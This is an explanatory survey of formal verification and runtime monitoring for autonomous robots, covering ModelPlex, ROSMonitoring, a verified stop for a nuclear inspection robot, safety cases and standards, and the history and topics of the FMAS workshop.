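A proof in differential dynamic logic (dL) applies to the real car only while the car behaves like the model. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, generates monitors that check whether it does. ModelPlex starts with a logical formula that is true when some run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. It then uses dL proof steps to reduce this formula to arithmetic that the car's computer can evaluate quickly. Because the reduction is itself a proof, engineers need not trust a handwritten translation from the model to the monitor.

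One such monitor checks the controller's decisions before the car carries them out. In the example, it accepts full braking at any time, but acceleration only if there is enough room. Another compares the car's motion with the differential equations. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at 3 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in the model. The car has accelerated to 11 m/s and has 12.1 metres left, exactly enough to stop according to the model. After half a second of braking, its speed should be 8.5 m/s, but it is 9.5 m/s, so the monitor reports that the model no longer fits.

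By then the car needs 15 metres to stop and has about 7 left, so it will cross the line even though the monitor has detected the wrong assumption. A gentle brake test earlier in the journey might have exposed the problem in time. Real measurements are also noisy, so the model has to allow some deviation or the monitor will raise constant false alarms.

ModelPlex depends on accurate sensors, a correct proof and a fallback action that works. If the monitor rejects a decision while the model still holds, the car can brake and the safety proof still applies. Once the car's motion no longer matches the model, braking may still be the best choice, but the proof no longer guarantees the result. The survey by Luckcuck and colleagues describes a team that applied ModelPlex to a rover and generated its monitors automatically from verified dL models.

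### Monitors for robots that run ROS

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software platform in which programs called nodes exchange messages. Nodes publish streams of data, such as distance readings, on *topics* and send requests through *services*. ROSMonitoring places monitors between the nodes. Each monitor passes the messages it intercepts to an *oracle*, a separate program that checks them against a formula. The monitor can record violations or filter out the offending messages. Engineers can switch to a different logic by replacing the oracle, without altering the robot's programs.

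*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) extended the tool to services and addressed the problem that messages on different topics can arrive out of order. A monitor might receive "battery low" before the reading that caused it and wrongly report a violation. The new version can hold messages until it has at least one from every channel, then release the oldest first.

The team tested this on the battery system of a firefighting drone, with ten runs for each arrangement. Every verdict was correct with reordering, while every run without it produced frequent false reports of violations. But reordering caused long delays, because one of the channels carried a message only when the battery's status changed. About 60 battery readings built up before the charge fell to 40 per cent and triggered a message. At 25 readings a second, the earliest would have waited roughly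 two seconds, which is too long for a robot that has to stop within half a second. Reordering can also bring the system to a standstill if the monitor is holding a message that another node needs before it can send the next one. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues recommend reordering for safety-critical systems in which timing is not the main concern.

ROS handles robot tasks that take time, such as driving across a room, through *actions*, which a program can request, follow and cancel. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) added support for monitoring actions. When the monitor detects a violation, it can refuse a request that has not reached the robot's controller. Once the controller has accepted the request, the monitor has to cancel the action, because blocking the progress reports would hide the movement without stopping it.

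They tried the extension on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Standard ROS packages control the wheels and the arm separately, so neither package checks what the other is doing. In one scenario, a program requested that the gripper open while the robot was carrying a box. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor it rejected the request and drove on.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando also measured the delay in a benchmark of short calculations. With one pair of programs exchanging requests, monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. Across all 7,600 settings, the median run took 6.5 times as long as without monitoring. In the largest setting, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, or about 20 milliseconds extra per action. That delay matters little for a drive across a room but could matter for rapid corrections to an arm. The oracle in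 this test approved everything without evaluating a formula, so one that does evaluate formulas could take longer. The actions also ran one at a time, so the test does not show what happens when the monitor has to handle several at once.

### A verified stop for a nuclear inspection robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built an override much like Simplex for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary, unverified ROS software plans the route and sends speed commands to the wheels. A separate belief-desire-intention agent has a single plan, which is to stop the robot if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. When the agent requests a stop, a small program between the planner and the wheels replaces every speed command with zero.

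The team used a model checker to prove that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. They used Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, to prove that a model of the small program outputs zero speed whenever somebody has requested a stop. The original requirement was that the robot stop "immediately", but the model checker could not handle explicit times, so the team proved a version without a deadline. The proofs also leave out sensor errors, delayed messages and the brakes.

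In simulation, the planner came too close to obstacles so often that the team had to adjust the planner's settings, and the override still stepped in several times. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time the researchers moved cones and barrels into its path, but they do not report how many trials they ran. The 5-centimetre limit is the same at every speed, but a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is moving at about 0.3 m/s or slower, even if it reacts instantly.

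Stopping may not be safe either, because the robot could stop beside a hazard, as Benjumea and colleagues point out. The override blocks reversing as well as driving forward, so a robot that stops next to a wall may be unable to back away. The team hopes to add more complex responses, such as returning to a door, and acknowledges that a hardware cut-off could do everything the present agent does. The prototype also runs the planner and the agent on the same computer with the same laser scanner, so one failure could disable both. The final design is supposed to separate the planner from the agent.

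### Keeping a factory robot away from people

The Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests how well robots adapt to changing tasks in a simulated factory. In the 2020 edition, a robot could hit a simulated worker and still get the highest score. Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, used ROSMonitoring to check the distance between them 100 times a second. Their minimum distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people:

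d = k_H(t₁ + t₂) + k_R t₁ + B + δ

The person moves at speed k_H and the robot at k_R. The safety system takes time t₁ to react, and the robot takes time t₂ to stop. B is the robot's stopping distance, and δ is an extra margin. The monitor uses t₁ = 1 second, t₂ = 1.5 seconds, B = 0 and δ = 2.6 metres. If the person walks at 1.5 m/s and the robot moves at 1 m/s, they must stay at least 3.75 + 1 + 2.6 = 7.35 metres apart.

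This formula includes a prediction of how far the person and the robot will move before the robot stops, so an override triggered at this distance would have time to work, unlike the alarm at 0.8 seconds in the earlier example. But the monitor only logs an error. Setting B = 0 is also questionable, since a robot that slows evenly from 1 m/s over 1.5 seconds travels 0.75 metres, though the large margin more than covers this. Ferrando and colleagues show the monitor detecting a robot about to hit a worker, but give no detection rates. The simulator also supplies exact positions and speeds, which a real factory would have to estimate with sensors.

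Researchers have tested ROSMonitoring on a physical robot at least once. Farrell and colleagues describe a space debris removal robot whose monitors detected deliberately introduced faults.

### Combining monitors with language models

*Watchdogs and Oracles*, a vision paper Ferrando (2025) presented at FMAS, proposes using monitors and language models to support each other. A language model could translate English requirements into formulas, which engineers would check before building a monitor. It could also help a monitor predict what will happen next. For example, a model trained on driving records might infer that a car is likely to brake when a pedestrian is near a crossing, which would let the monitor estimate the risk of a violation earlier. A monitor, in turn, could check a language model's output before a robot acts on it. Ferrando cites RvLLM, a system that checks a model's answers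 against rules about a subject and makes the model try again or decline to answer if an answer breaks a rule.

The paper reports no experiments, but it lists several risks. Language models make mistakes, and a subtle error in a formula could undermine the monitor that uses it. The models may also respond too slowly, for example by taking a second when a robot has half a second to stop. Unfamiliar situations or deliberate attacks could cause errors in both the model and the monitor. Engineers may find the combined system hard to understand, and it may be unclear who is responsible when a monitor fails to block a model's bad suggestion.

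Ferrando's main safeguard is to discard unreliable predictions and return to ordinary monitoring, so that the language model's failure never makes the verdicts wrong. The system would need a way to recognise unreliable predictions, and an ordinary monitor may give its verdict too late, as with the stopping robot. An override that must work without the language model therefore needs its own model of how the robot moves and brakes.

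Checking a language model's output is easier to arrange, because the monitor does not need access to the model's internals. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes this case for military staff work, where models handle evacuation requests and other messages written under pressure. Armed forces buy these models from vendors, who update them on their own schedule, so the forces cannot rely on retraining to correct a fault. They can control the connection between the model and the systems it acts on, so the paper places the monitor there.

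## Combining results into a safety case

The evidence for the nuclear inspection robot in the last section consisted of two proofs and some trials of the whole robot. Most verified robots have a similar mixture, so somebody has to work out what the combined evidence shows before a robot is deployed.

### Why one technique is not enough

The 2026 report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell and colleagues) uses a planetary rover to illustrate the problem. The rover was first described in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019). It has four components: a vision system that interprets camera images, a planner that works out possible routes to the next inspection point, an agent that chooses one, and a hardware interface that sends commands to the motors. Engineers may have no access to the vision system's code, in which case they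 have to test it from outside. The planner and the agent follow explicit rules, so engineers can prove properties of them.

Even one component may need two techniques. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier rover for which a model checker could verify a detailed model of the planner only on grids of up to 4 × 4 squares. The team turned to proofs in Event-B, which cover a grid of any size, but had to use a simpler model of the planner.

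### Contracts between components

*Modular verification* gives each component an assumption/guarantee specification, or contract. The rover's contracts use first-order logic, which can express "every" (∀) and "some" (∃). If A is what a component assumes about its input and G is what it guarantees about its output, its contract is:

A(input) → F G(output)

As before, F means "eventually". The rover's agent assumes that every route in the planner's set, PlanSet, contains the goal. It guarantees that the route it chooses belongs to the set and is shorter than all the others:

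plan ∈ PlanSet ∧ ∀p ((p ∈ PlanSet ∧ p ≠ plan) → length(plan) < length(p))

This formula has two flaws. If two routes tie for shortest, no choice satisfies it. Replacing < with ≤ fixes this. If the planner finds no route, the agent's assumption is still true, because an empty set contains no route that misses the goal, but the agent has nothing to choose from. Adding the assumption that the set is not empty fixes this.

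Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, an FMAS paper, give a rule for chaining contracts. Let A₁ and G₁ belong to the planner, and A₂ and G₂ to the agent, which receives the planner's output:

- The planner satisfies A₁ → F G₁.
- The agent satisfies A₂ → F G₂.
- The planner's guarantee implies the agent's assumption: G₁ → A₂.
- Therefore A₁ → F G₂.

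If the planner's assumption holds, its guarantee will eventually hold. The agent's assumption then holds too, so the agent's guarantee eventually follows. In a three-part version of the rover, applying the rule twice shows that valid camera input eventually leads to the shortest route. The rule relies only on the contracts, so engineers can check each component with whatever method suits it.

Without deadlines in the contracts, the result doesn't show that the rover reacts before it reaches a rock. If the contracts limited vision to 0.1 seconds, the planner to 0.3 and the agent to 0.1, these times could be added to show that the rover chooses its route within half a second.

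Luckcuck and colleagues add rules for components that branch, join or form loops. They also add software that generates monitors from the contracts. They tried the method on a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a nuclear waste store. They used a model checker to verify the agent's program. They read the code for the component that estimates the rover's position, because the simulated sensors had no noise and a simulated test would have revealed little.

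They tested navigation in 47 simulated runs. The rover stopped an average of 21.4 centimetres from its goal, within the 25-centimetre tolerance they had set, so they concluded that the component met its contract. But the worst run ended 43 centimetres away, so at least one run failed. The reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres cannot be right, because with a best run of 8 centimetres and a worst of 43, it must be at least 3.7 centimetres.

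Engineers apply the chaining rules by hand, and the link between a contract and the check on its component is informal, so a mismatch between the two can go unnoticed. For example, one of the agent's guarantees is meant to send the rover to the exit if radiation is high or no waypoints remain. As printed, the formula applies to every waypoint number, not only the rover's current one. Because the last waypoint never has a successor, the formula requires the rover to head for the exit from the start. A sensible agent would not do this, but it could still pass its own check.

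### Removing debris from orbit

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar mixture of techniques to physical hardware. The system is a robot arm on a spacecraft that grips a spent rocket motor by its nozzle and pulls it closer. A depth camera supplies a *point cloud*, a set of points on the surfaces in view. The software removes the background and stray points, divides the nozzle into smooth patches, works out a grip for each patch and picks the best.

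The software was almost finished when verification began. The team first modelled the system in AADL, a language for describing hardware and software components and the data that pass between them. Modelling led them to split one block of code into two components, one to prepare the image and one to choose the grip, so that each could have its own requirements.

The team then wrote 20 requirements. Two were general: the spacecraft must grip the target at the best point and draw it closer, and it must not collide with the target. The other 18 supplied the details. The team put all 20 into the restricted English of FRET, NASA's requirements tool, but one lost its meaning because "several candidate grasping points" became a requirement that the number of candidates be zero or more, which is always true.

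To prove properties of the two software components, the team rewrote them in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier also used for the nuclear robot. They proved that the prepared image is never empty and never has more points than the original, and that the function for selecting a grip returns the one with the best angle score. If removing the background would remove every point, their model keeps the original image, which satisfies the requirement but leaves the background in. The proofs apply to this hand translation, which simplifies the library functions used by the real Python code.

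For eight requirements, mostly about physical behaviour, the team generated monitors with ROSMonitoring. These read log files after each run, so they could detect a violation but not prevent one. In a weightless simulation, with a 500-kilogram spacecraft and a 9-kilogram target, the system met the requirements. The team then moved to a laboratory testbed, where one robot arm did the gripping and another moved the target as if it were weightless. The monitors now reported two violations:

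| Requirement | What the hardware revealed | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 metres | The arm's safety mode enforced a shorter pull | 0.2 to 0.5 metres |
| Grip with a force of 180 newtons | This was the gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it | 100 to 180 newtons |

The system met the revised requirements partly because the team had changed them to suit the equipment. The team chose the new grip range through experiments. This is reasonable for the testbed, but the experiments don't show whether 100 newtons would hold a real rocket motor in orbit.

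Finally, the team deliberately reduced the grip to 40 newtons. The target slipped out during the pull, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported it. This confirms that the monitors can detect such a fault, but one fault is little evidence of how many others they would miss.

The team neither proved nor monitored three of the requirements. They placed the camera at the right distance by hand and judged the arm's path by watching it. They also kept the target motionless before contact, as required. In orbit, the spacecraft would first have to match the target's rotation, and something would have to confirm that it had.

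Farrell and colleagues say the system's modular design made late verification manageable. Having working software also helped, because they could look for cases that broke a requirement and then correct the requirement or the model.

### The reality gap and the operational design domain

The short pull and the weak grip are examples of the *reality gap* between a verified model or simulation and the real system. Because of this gap, a result can fail to hold for the real robot even when the robot is doing the job its designers intended.

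The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is expected to work reliably. For a delivery robot, it might be dry indoor floors, speeds up to 2 metres per second and no stairs. Evidence gathered for these conditions doesn't cover a wet car park. In the debris case, a tumbling target would be outside the domain. If the gripper reaches only 150 newtons, the conditions are still within the domain, but the model is wrong.

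Engineers can narrow the reality gap by comparing the model with the hardware, as the debris team did. To keep a robot inside its domain, they have to restrict where it works, or detect when conditions change and have it respond safely. The 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues describes a mine-inspection drone that is meant to retrace its path and land if, for example, it loses its signal.

A domain can also be hard to define. The report cites people carrying umbrellas, who may be rare in a network's training data, and kinds of road furniture that first appear after training. A car could encounter either on a road that satisfies every written condition of its domain.

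### Where a proof enters a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, as the team behind the underwater vehicle in an earlier section did.

Take the delivery robot from the first section, which needs 3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second if its software reacts within half a second. A case that it will not hit a wall might include these claims:

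| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The controller always leaves enough room to stop | Proof about the model |
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 1 m/s² | Tests on the building's floors with a full load |
| The software reacts within half a second | Timing measurements on the robot's computer |
| The distance reading is accurate enough | Sensor calibration |
| The code behaves like the model | Code review, a further proof or a monitor |
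| The robot stays on the floors tested | Locked doors and limits in its map |

The proof supports only the first claim. The other five come from its assumptions, so the engineers know what to measure. If they later fit different brakes, they have to repeat the brake tests, but the proof still holds as long as the new brakes reach 1 m/s².

The philosopher James Fetzer doubted that verifying a model of a program could show how dependable the program itself is. Gleirscher and colleagues discuss this objection alongside MacKenzie's three sources of knowledge about dependability: observation, expert authority and deduction from models. A safety case can use all three. This partly answers Fetzer, because measurements and reviews connect the model to the machine, but the conclusion is then no more certain than those measurements and reviews. Gleirscher and colleagues also warn that such cases can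 be laborious to write and complicated to maintain.

### What the rules ask for

Aviation has the clearest rules about proofs. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software since 2011, sets stricter objectives for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Its formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developers must justify their assumptions. They must still test the software on the type of computer the aircraft uses, because a proof about code doesn't show that the hardware runs it correctly.

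Neural networks fit this approach badly because developers following DO-178C must trace code back to requirements, and no single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed "learning assurance", in which developers provide evidence about the training data, the training process and the trained model's behaviour within a defined operational domain. The paper was guidance, not regulation, and it covered systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous ones. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE joined in 2019 to write a process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

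For driverless vehicles, UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists many topics that the case must address but does not prescribe a technique, so a proof can be used but is not required. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the component, attention to its data throughout its life, and an argument that it is safe enough. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

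In their 2026 report, Farrell and colleagues judge that existing standards do not suit systems that learn, adapt and work in open environments. They mention IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard for fail-safe design, and a companion, then still in preparation, on how to intervene when an autonomous system behaves abnormally. They list reusable patterns for safety cases as a goal 10 to 20 years away and broad regulatory acceptance as one more than 20 years away.

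### Why a nuclear robot needs a separate safety system

Nuclear sites already handle hard-to-verify equipment by adding a *safety instrumented function*, a component that only responds to a particular hazard. In the inspection robot built by Benjumea and colleagues, this component is the agent that stops the robot near obstacles. The robot's navigation software estimates its position from laser scans, and noise or errors can occasionally cause unsafe movements. With a separate safety system, the argument about collisions can rest on a small program that engineers can verify, instead of on all the navigation software.

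Farrell and colleagues report that the safety and control systems must be physically separate and independent, with enough redundancy to be reliable. To illustrate why with invented figures, suppose the navigation software fails to avoid 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the safety system fails to stop the robot 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the navigation failures instead come from a faulty laser scanner that the safety system also uses, both systems fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, 100 times as often.

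The prototype's shared scanner and computer leave it with this weakness, which no proof about the agent can remove.

### Adding up the evidence

No accepted method combines proofs, tests and simulations into a single level of confidence. In their 2019 paper, Farrell and colleagues listed three kinds of check (testing, simulation-based testing and formal methods) and gave each of the rover's four components a point for every kind that engineers could apply to it. Vision scored one, the hardware interface two, and the planner and the agent three each. The total was 9 out of 12, which they called a confidence of 75 per cent.

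The score is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Dropping the only tests of the vision system would lower it to 67 per cent, and so would dropping one of the three checks on the planner, but only the first would leave a component with no evidence. When Cardoso and colleagues returned to the idea a year later, they kept the table of checks but did not calculate a percentage.

Their underlying argument is stronger than the score. A proof usually covers a simplified model, whereas a test can run the real code, so a component that passes both deserves more confidence than one that passes either alone. Webster and others went further, using model checking, simulation and physical experiments to study a robot that hands table legs to a person. When one technique revealed a problem, they corrected the models or requirements used in the others. This improves each piece of evidence but doesn't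 establish how much confidence all the evidence provides together.

Another approach is to estimate the chance that each contract fails. The chance that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the failures are related. If vision fails in 5 per cent of missions and the hardware interface in 1 per cent, and the other two components never fail, at least 94 per cent of missions go as specified. Tests can provide only rough estimates of these failure rates. Even 47 successes in 47 runs would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of about 6 per cent.

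A proof shows that the planner works whenever the proof's assumptions hold, but it doesn't give a failure rate. If an engineer is "99 per cent sure" of those assumptions, that figure is a judgement, not a count of failures. Adding the remaining 1 per cent to a measured failure rate gives a total that depends heavily on the engineer. The computer scientist Peter Naur held that a proof is convincing because of how its argument is organised, not how formal it is. On that view, a safety case should set out its evidence and assumptions for a reviewer to judge, without reducing them to a score.

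In their 2026 report, Farrell and colleagues treat the question as open and also ask the more basic question of whether the different techniques check the same property at all. In the debris case, the simulated gripper met a requirement of 180 newtons and the real one met a requirement of 100 to 180 newtons, so the two results support different claims about the grip.

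## How FMAS brings researchers together

Marie Farrell, who helped verify both the debris-removal arm and the nuclear inspection robot, is also a founder of the FMAS workshop. At workshops like this, researchers present papers and discuss unfinished work, usually over a day or two and often alongside a larger conference.

### From Porto to Southampton

The idea for FMAS came from conversations between Farrell, Matt Luckcuck and Michael Fisher during a research project on robotics and AI in the British nuclear industry, according to Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2023) in *Proceedings Fifth International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*. The three had also written the 2018 survey of robot verification cited in earlier sections, with Louise Dennis and Clare Dixon. The organisers do not mention the survey in their account of the founding, but the key challenges in their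 calls for papers include two of its main concerns, unpredictable environments and evidence for certification, as well as verifying a system's decisions.

The first FMAS was a one-day event in Porto on 11 October 2019. FMAS's *Program for Friday, October 11th* (2019) lists two invited talks and five papers, three of them about road vehicles. The organisers did not know whether there would be a second edition. The pandemic then forced the workshop online for two years. *Proceedings Second Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) reports only six submissions. A year later, *Proceedings Third Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Farrell and Luckcuck, 2021) reports 18, more than in the first two years together.

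| Year | Place | Host conference | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Porto | FM | 11 at most | 5 |
| 2020 | Online | None | 6 | 5 |
| 2021 | Online | None | 18 | 12 |
| 2022 | Berlin | SEFM | 20 | 14 |
| 2023 | Leiden | iFM | 25 | 15 |
| 2024 | Manchester | iFM | 19 | 14 |
| 2025 | Paris | iFM | 16 | 10 |

The limit for 2019 follows from Farrell and Luckcuck's 2021 comparison. The number of submissions in 2022 follows from the organisers' remark that they received five more in 2023. The figure of 14 acceptances is the number of FMAS talks on the programme in *Fourth Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2022). The organisers scheduled the eighth edition for 17 and 18 November 2026 in Southampton, alongside the International Conference on Formal Engineering Methods.

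In 2023 the organisers took three years of growth as a sign that FMAS had become a reputable place to publish. Submissions then fell by 36 per cent in two years. They came from 10 countries in 2024 and 12 in 2025, and the organisers found this range encouraging in both years.

Submissions first fell from 25 to 19, entirely because short papers dropped from 11 to 5. Long papers stayed at 14, so researchers were still sending finished work but fewer early ideas. They also had more places to submit papers. Several large conferences have run special tracks on autonomous systems, and a conference series on engineering reliable autonomous systems, sponsored by the engineering association IEEE, began in 2024. Nobody has shown that these drew papers away from FMAS.

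### What each part of the format does

A host conference provides a venue and a wider audience. In Leiden, for example, FMAS shared an invited speaker with iFM, a conference on combining formal methods, and the two held a joint session with two iFM papers and one FMAS paper. But every host so far has been a formal methods conference. Roboticists who don't already attend such conferences have to make a special trip, which makes it harder for FMAS to bring them together with formal methods researchers.

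Each paper gets at least three reviews from the programme committee, and the reviewers know who wrote it. In 2025 the committee had 40 members for 16 submissions, so each member had little more than one review to write and could be thorough. Between 2020 and 2025, FMAS accepted 70 of 104 submissions, about two thirds. Acceptance therefore shows that specialists found a paper sound and relevant, not that it beat strong competition. Four of the ten papers in 2025 had a committee member among their authors, which is hard to avoid in a small field. Reviewers also miss mistakes, such as the one about keep-out formulas in that year's space requirements paper.

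Until 2021, authors chose only between short and long papers. Since 2022 there have been four categories:

- *Vision papers*, of up to 6 pages, propose directions for research.
- *Research previews*, also of up to 6 pages, describe well-defined ideas at an early stage. The organisers particularly welcome these from PhD students.
- *Experience reports*, of up to 15 pages, pass on lessons from applying formal methods in practice.
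- *Regular papers*, also of up to 15 pages, cover completed applications, new methods and evaluations.

The organisers want to stop reviewers from rejecting an early idea because it looks unfinished beside a completed study. Work on traffic rules shows how this can help. At the first FMAS, Gleifer Alves presented a design for building the rules of the road into a software agent. In 2021 Alves and Maike Schwammberger translated three British junction rules into logic, and in 2022 they published a research preview on turning such rules into models that verification tools can check. The preview contained little more than a plan, but other researchers could comment on it before the two had done most of the work.

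Experience reports are the papers most likely to show what happens outside the laboratory, but they are rare. Luckcuck and Xu counted three among the 14 papers accepted in 2024, and the ten accepted in 2025 included none.

The papers from 2020 onwards appear in Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science (EPTCS), an open-access series, so engineers without access to a university library can read them. Authors can later expand their work for a journal. To mark the first five years, four FMAS organisers edited a special issue of *Science of Computer Programming*, which was also open to work that had not appeared at the workshop. They planned further special issues for the papers from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

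Remote attendance began as a necessity. The 2021 edition was online and free, and 168 people registered, according to VALU3S's *The third workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems*. About 40 to 60 attended each session. FMAS's *CfP* (2026) still offers free online participation, but at least one author of each paper has to pay for on-site registration, even if they present remotely. The association Formal Methods Europe has paid for student travel grants, and in 2022 its sponsorship let the organisers refund student authors' registration.

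The organisers also publish notes, sticky notes and whiteboards from the discussion sessions so that researchers can search them for unsolved problems. FMAS's *2024 Discussion* lists that year's subjects as the difficulties of working in the physical world, the use of AI in formal methods, and the effects on society. These notes record doubts and half-formed questions that seldom reach a finished paper, but not how many people shared them.

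Farrell and Luckcuck did almost all the work of organising FMAS for its first four years. By 2023 they considered that unsustainable and brought in two colleagues. The organising committee for 2026 has ten members.

### How the topics changed

The five papers in the 2020 volume cover modelling people who work beside robots, chaining contracts between components, monitoring an autonomous aircraft, deriving safety controllers from hazard analyses, and decision-making in systems that adapt themselves. None is mainly about a neural network or another learning-enabled component.

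By 2023, five of the 15 papers at FMAS were about machine-learning components. They covered verifying a wider range of neural networks, training networks to respect logical rules, checking a classifier of railway signs, verifying audio classifiers, and monitoring agents that learn by trial and error. That year's programme was the first to include a session on neural networks.

The 2025 volume did not continue the trend. Two of its ten papers are clearly about learned systems. One studies a classifier for use in space, and the other is Ferrando's proposal to combine monitors with language models. Others address older problems, such as writing requirements, simulating hybrid programs and testing industrial robots. With so few papers, a single one changes the share by ten percentage points, so these figures show only that learning has become a regular subject without displacing other subjects.

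FoMLAS's *Editor's Preface* (2023) describes a separate annual workshop for researchers who apply formal methods to autonomous systems that use machine learning. The workshop began in 2018, a year before FMAS, and takes place alongside a leading conference on computer-aided verification.

All three volumes include papers on monitoring and on people. The 2020 paper on modelling human workers was followed by work in 2023 on trust and on what a system should tell its user, and in 2025 on explaining a car's behaviour to the people inside it. For 2026 the organisers invited papers on combining logic with neural networks, including networks that write logical formulas.

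### AREA and the Lorentz Center meeting

Some researchers who study software agents, such as the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents described earlier, work on the same problems. Their counterpart to FMAS is AREA, the Workshop on Agents and Robots for reliable Engineered Autonomy, which belongs to the community that studies cognitive robots and groups of interacting agents.

The two groups already overlapped. Angelo Ferrando and Rafael Cardoso, for example, had spent years reviewing and writing papers for FMAS. They joined Farrell and Luckcuck in organising a five-day meeting of both groups at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in June 2024, with 30 participants. The programme mixed talks with group discussions on verification techniques, engineering for the real world, and software architecture. The 2026 report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* came out of this meeting.

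In it, Farrell and colleagues argue that FMAS often lacked detailed case studies on an industrial scale, which were more typical of AREA. They also think AREA's participants tended not to know the latest formal methods or what they could gain from them. The shortage of experience reports supports their view of FMAS, as does the makeup of its 2025 committee, where 3 of the 40 members worked for companies.

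The meeting did little to fill that gap directly. The report says that industry practitioners took part, but only one of the 31 organisers and participants it names has a company affiliation. Another works for the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and the rest are at universities and similar institutes.

The participants based their discussions on 11 case studies, including the debris-removal arm, the nuclear inspection robot and the underwater vehicle. Three others show how varied the problems were:

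- DAISY helps staff in a hospital emergency department assess new arrivals. It applies rules written by clinicians to vital signs, symptoms and other information, then suggests possible diagnoses and tests. A clinician makes the final decision. Its developers had not yet evaluated it with real patients.
- A firefighting drone looks for a fire on the wall of a building, flies close and sprays it. The drone has to locate the fire with its cameras and keep a safe distance.
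- In CoHoMa, a French army challenge, people in a vehicle work with robots to cross successive lines without being detected. One open question is how to guarantee that a robot will retrace its path if it loses contact.

One group tried to make it easier to choose a verification technique for such different systems. They scored each case from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including how open its environment is, how strict its regulators are and how quickly a person would have to take over. Engineers could then score the techniques on the same scales and look for a match. The group acknowledged that the scores were subjective. Every case also scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change, so these characteristics do little to distinguish the cases, although regulation and take-over time varied much more. The report doesn't include scores for the techniques, so nobody can yet use the method to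 choose one.

The discussion of architecture produced a more specific proposal to combine a BDI agent with MAPE-K, a loop that researchers often use to describe self-adaptive systems. In this loop, software monitors a system, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, using shared knowledge throughout. In an underwater robot, for instance, the agent could aim to inspect a pipe while the loop monitors the battery. When the charge runs low, the loop could change the agent's goal to returning to base. Engineers could trace the change through the loop's records and explain the robot's next moves from the agent's beliefs and goals. In another arrangement, the agent guards a separate controller, as in the nuclear robot. Farrell and colleagues leave verifying these combinations to future research.

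### A roadmap of more than 20 years

Near the end of the meeting's work, three groups each filled in a blank roadmap. They had to say what the future should look like, how to get there and which milestones matter. The organisers merged the answers and later drew up a list of things to produce:

| Period | Proposed results |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | Shared benchmark cases, common terminology, standard scoring schemes, templates for safety evidence |
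| 10 to 20 years | Languages for component contracts, automatic generation of monitors, reusable safety-case patterns, tools that work together |
| More than 20 years | Systems that verify themselves, broad acceptance by regulators, certified systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning |

The first row is the most practical because a research community can produce most of it without a breakthrough. Shared benchmarks would probably help most. The neural network competition described earlier lets researchers compare tools on the same problems every year, but Farrell and colleagues say that work on autonomous systems lacks common ways to compare approaches or measure progress.

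Software already generates monitors from temporal logic formulas. The roadmap's monitoring goal for the 2030s or 2040s is harder, because it involves systems that keep changing after deployment. A monitor built for a robot's original software might raise false alarms or miss real faults once the robot has learned a new way to move.

The roadmap does not specify who should do this work, what it would cost or how to tell when an item is finished. Farrell and colleagues concede that it needs more clearly defined results and call their list a starting point. The roadmap also reflects a discussion held two years before publication. The report discusses large language models only in terms of their energy use, although FMAS had by then published Ferrando's paper on using them with monitors.

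### The same people in several roles

All five people who wrote the 2018 survey attended the Lorentz Center meeting. Three of them had founded FMAS, and the other two, Dennis and Dixon, gave invited talks at its second and third editions. The 2026 report uses their survey's classification of the field's challenges. All of the report's 11 case studies except DAISY and the mine-inspection drone draw on publications that at least one meeting participant co-wrote.

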